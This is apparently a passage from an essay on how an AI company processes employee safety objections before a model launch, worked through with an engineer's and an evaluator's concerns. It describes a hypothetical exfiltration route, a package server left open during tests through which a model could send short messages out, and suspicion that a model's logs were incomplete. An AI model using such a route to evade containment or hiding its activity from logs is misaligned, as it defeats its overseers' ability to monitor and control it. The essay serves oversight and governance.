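The settings come first because checking them might resolve the objection in ten minutes. Their history matters because a server that is closed today may have been open during the tests. If the server had been closed throughout the tests, the engineer would have withdrawn her objection, as she had agreed to do, and nobody would have needed a hold.

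The server was open, and the three-day test shows that a package request can carry a short message out. The safety case has therefore lost its evidence for the claim, although the test does not prove that the model sent a message. The team searches the server's records of past requests, closes the route and repeats the tests that relied on isolation. If this takes ten days from the executive's decision on day 6, the launch is two days late. The executive could instead decide to launch on time, but she would have to write and sign her reasons for accepting the remaining doubt, and the engineer could appeal before the launch.

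If the safety team had missed its day 2 deadline, each day it was late would have delayed the launch by a day.

The evaluator's concern would fail most of the five questions on the day he raised it. Someone from outside the safety team interviews him, asking what he saw, which results bother him and what he expected instead. He remembers two tests in which the model worked for hours but the logs were oddly short. That gives the reviewer something to check, and the process takes half a day without delaying the launch.

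Suppose the logs turn out to be complete, and the model had spent the time waiting for a program to finish. The reviewer closes the question about the logs. The evaluator is still uneasy and can't say why, so the record keeps his original words, marked as unresolved, and the launch goes ahead. If two other people independently write something similar about the same tests, the company has a reason to look again that no single report could have provided.

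The later checks take little effort and are easy to forget. An auditor should look at the package server's settings again, because somebody may have reopened it to save time on the next model. She should also check what has happened to the engineer. Since the dismissals at OpenAI, colleagues would notice if a critic lost her projects a few months after she delayed a launch.
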